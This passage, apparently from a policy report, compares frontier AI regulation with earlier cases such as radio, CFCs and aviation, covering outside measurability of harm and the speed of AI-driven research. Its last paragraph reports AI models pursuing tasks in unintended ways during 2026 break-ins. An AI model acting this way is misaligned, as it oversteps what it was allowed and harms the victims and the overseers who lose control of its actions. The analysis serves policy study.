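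The cases also suggest, more tentatively, that it matters whether outsiders can measure the harm without relying on the companies. Outsiders could count plane crashes, hear interference and detect CFCs in the air. They have no comparable measure for facial recognition or social media, and nobody can say with confidence whether the rules there have worked. Frontier AI could resemble either group. Victims can sometimes detect a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but only people with access to an unreleased model can detect a dangerous ability in it.

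Frontier AI differs from all eight earlier cases because AI models now do a growing share of the research behind the next models. The Radio Act came a little over six years after the first regular broadcasts, and a treaty on CFCs came thirteen years after the first warning about them. Radio interference and CFCs were still much the same problems after those delays, but an AI law that took six years would apply to systems its authors had not seen when they began writing it.

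AI models also differ from earlier products because they can pursue a task in ways their makers never intended, as they did in the 2026 break-ins. A reactor or a refrigerant does not do this. No earlier industry asked for regulation while warning that its own product might kill everyone. If that warning is right, the historical record cannot include a case of the worst outcome, because no one would have survived to record it.
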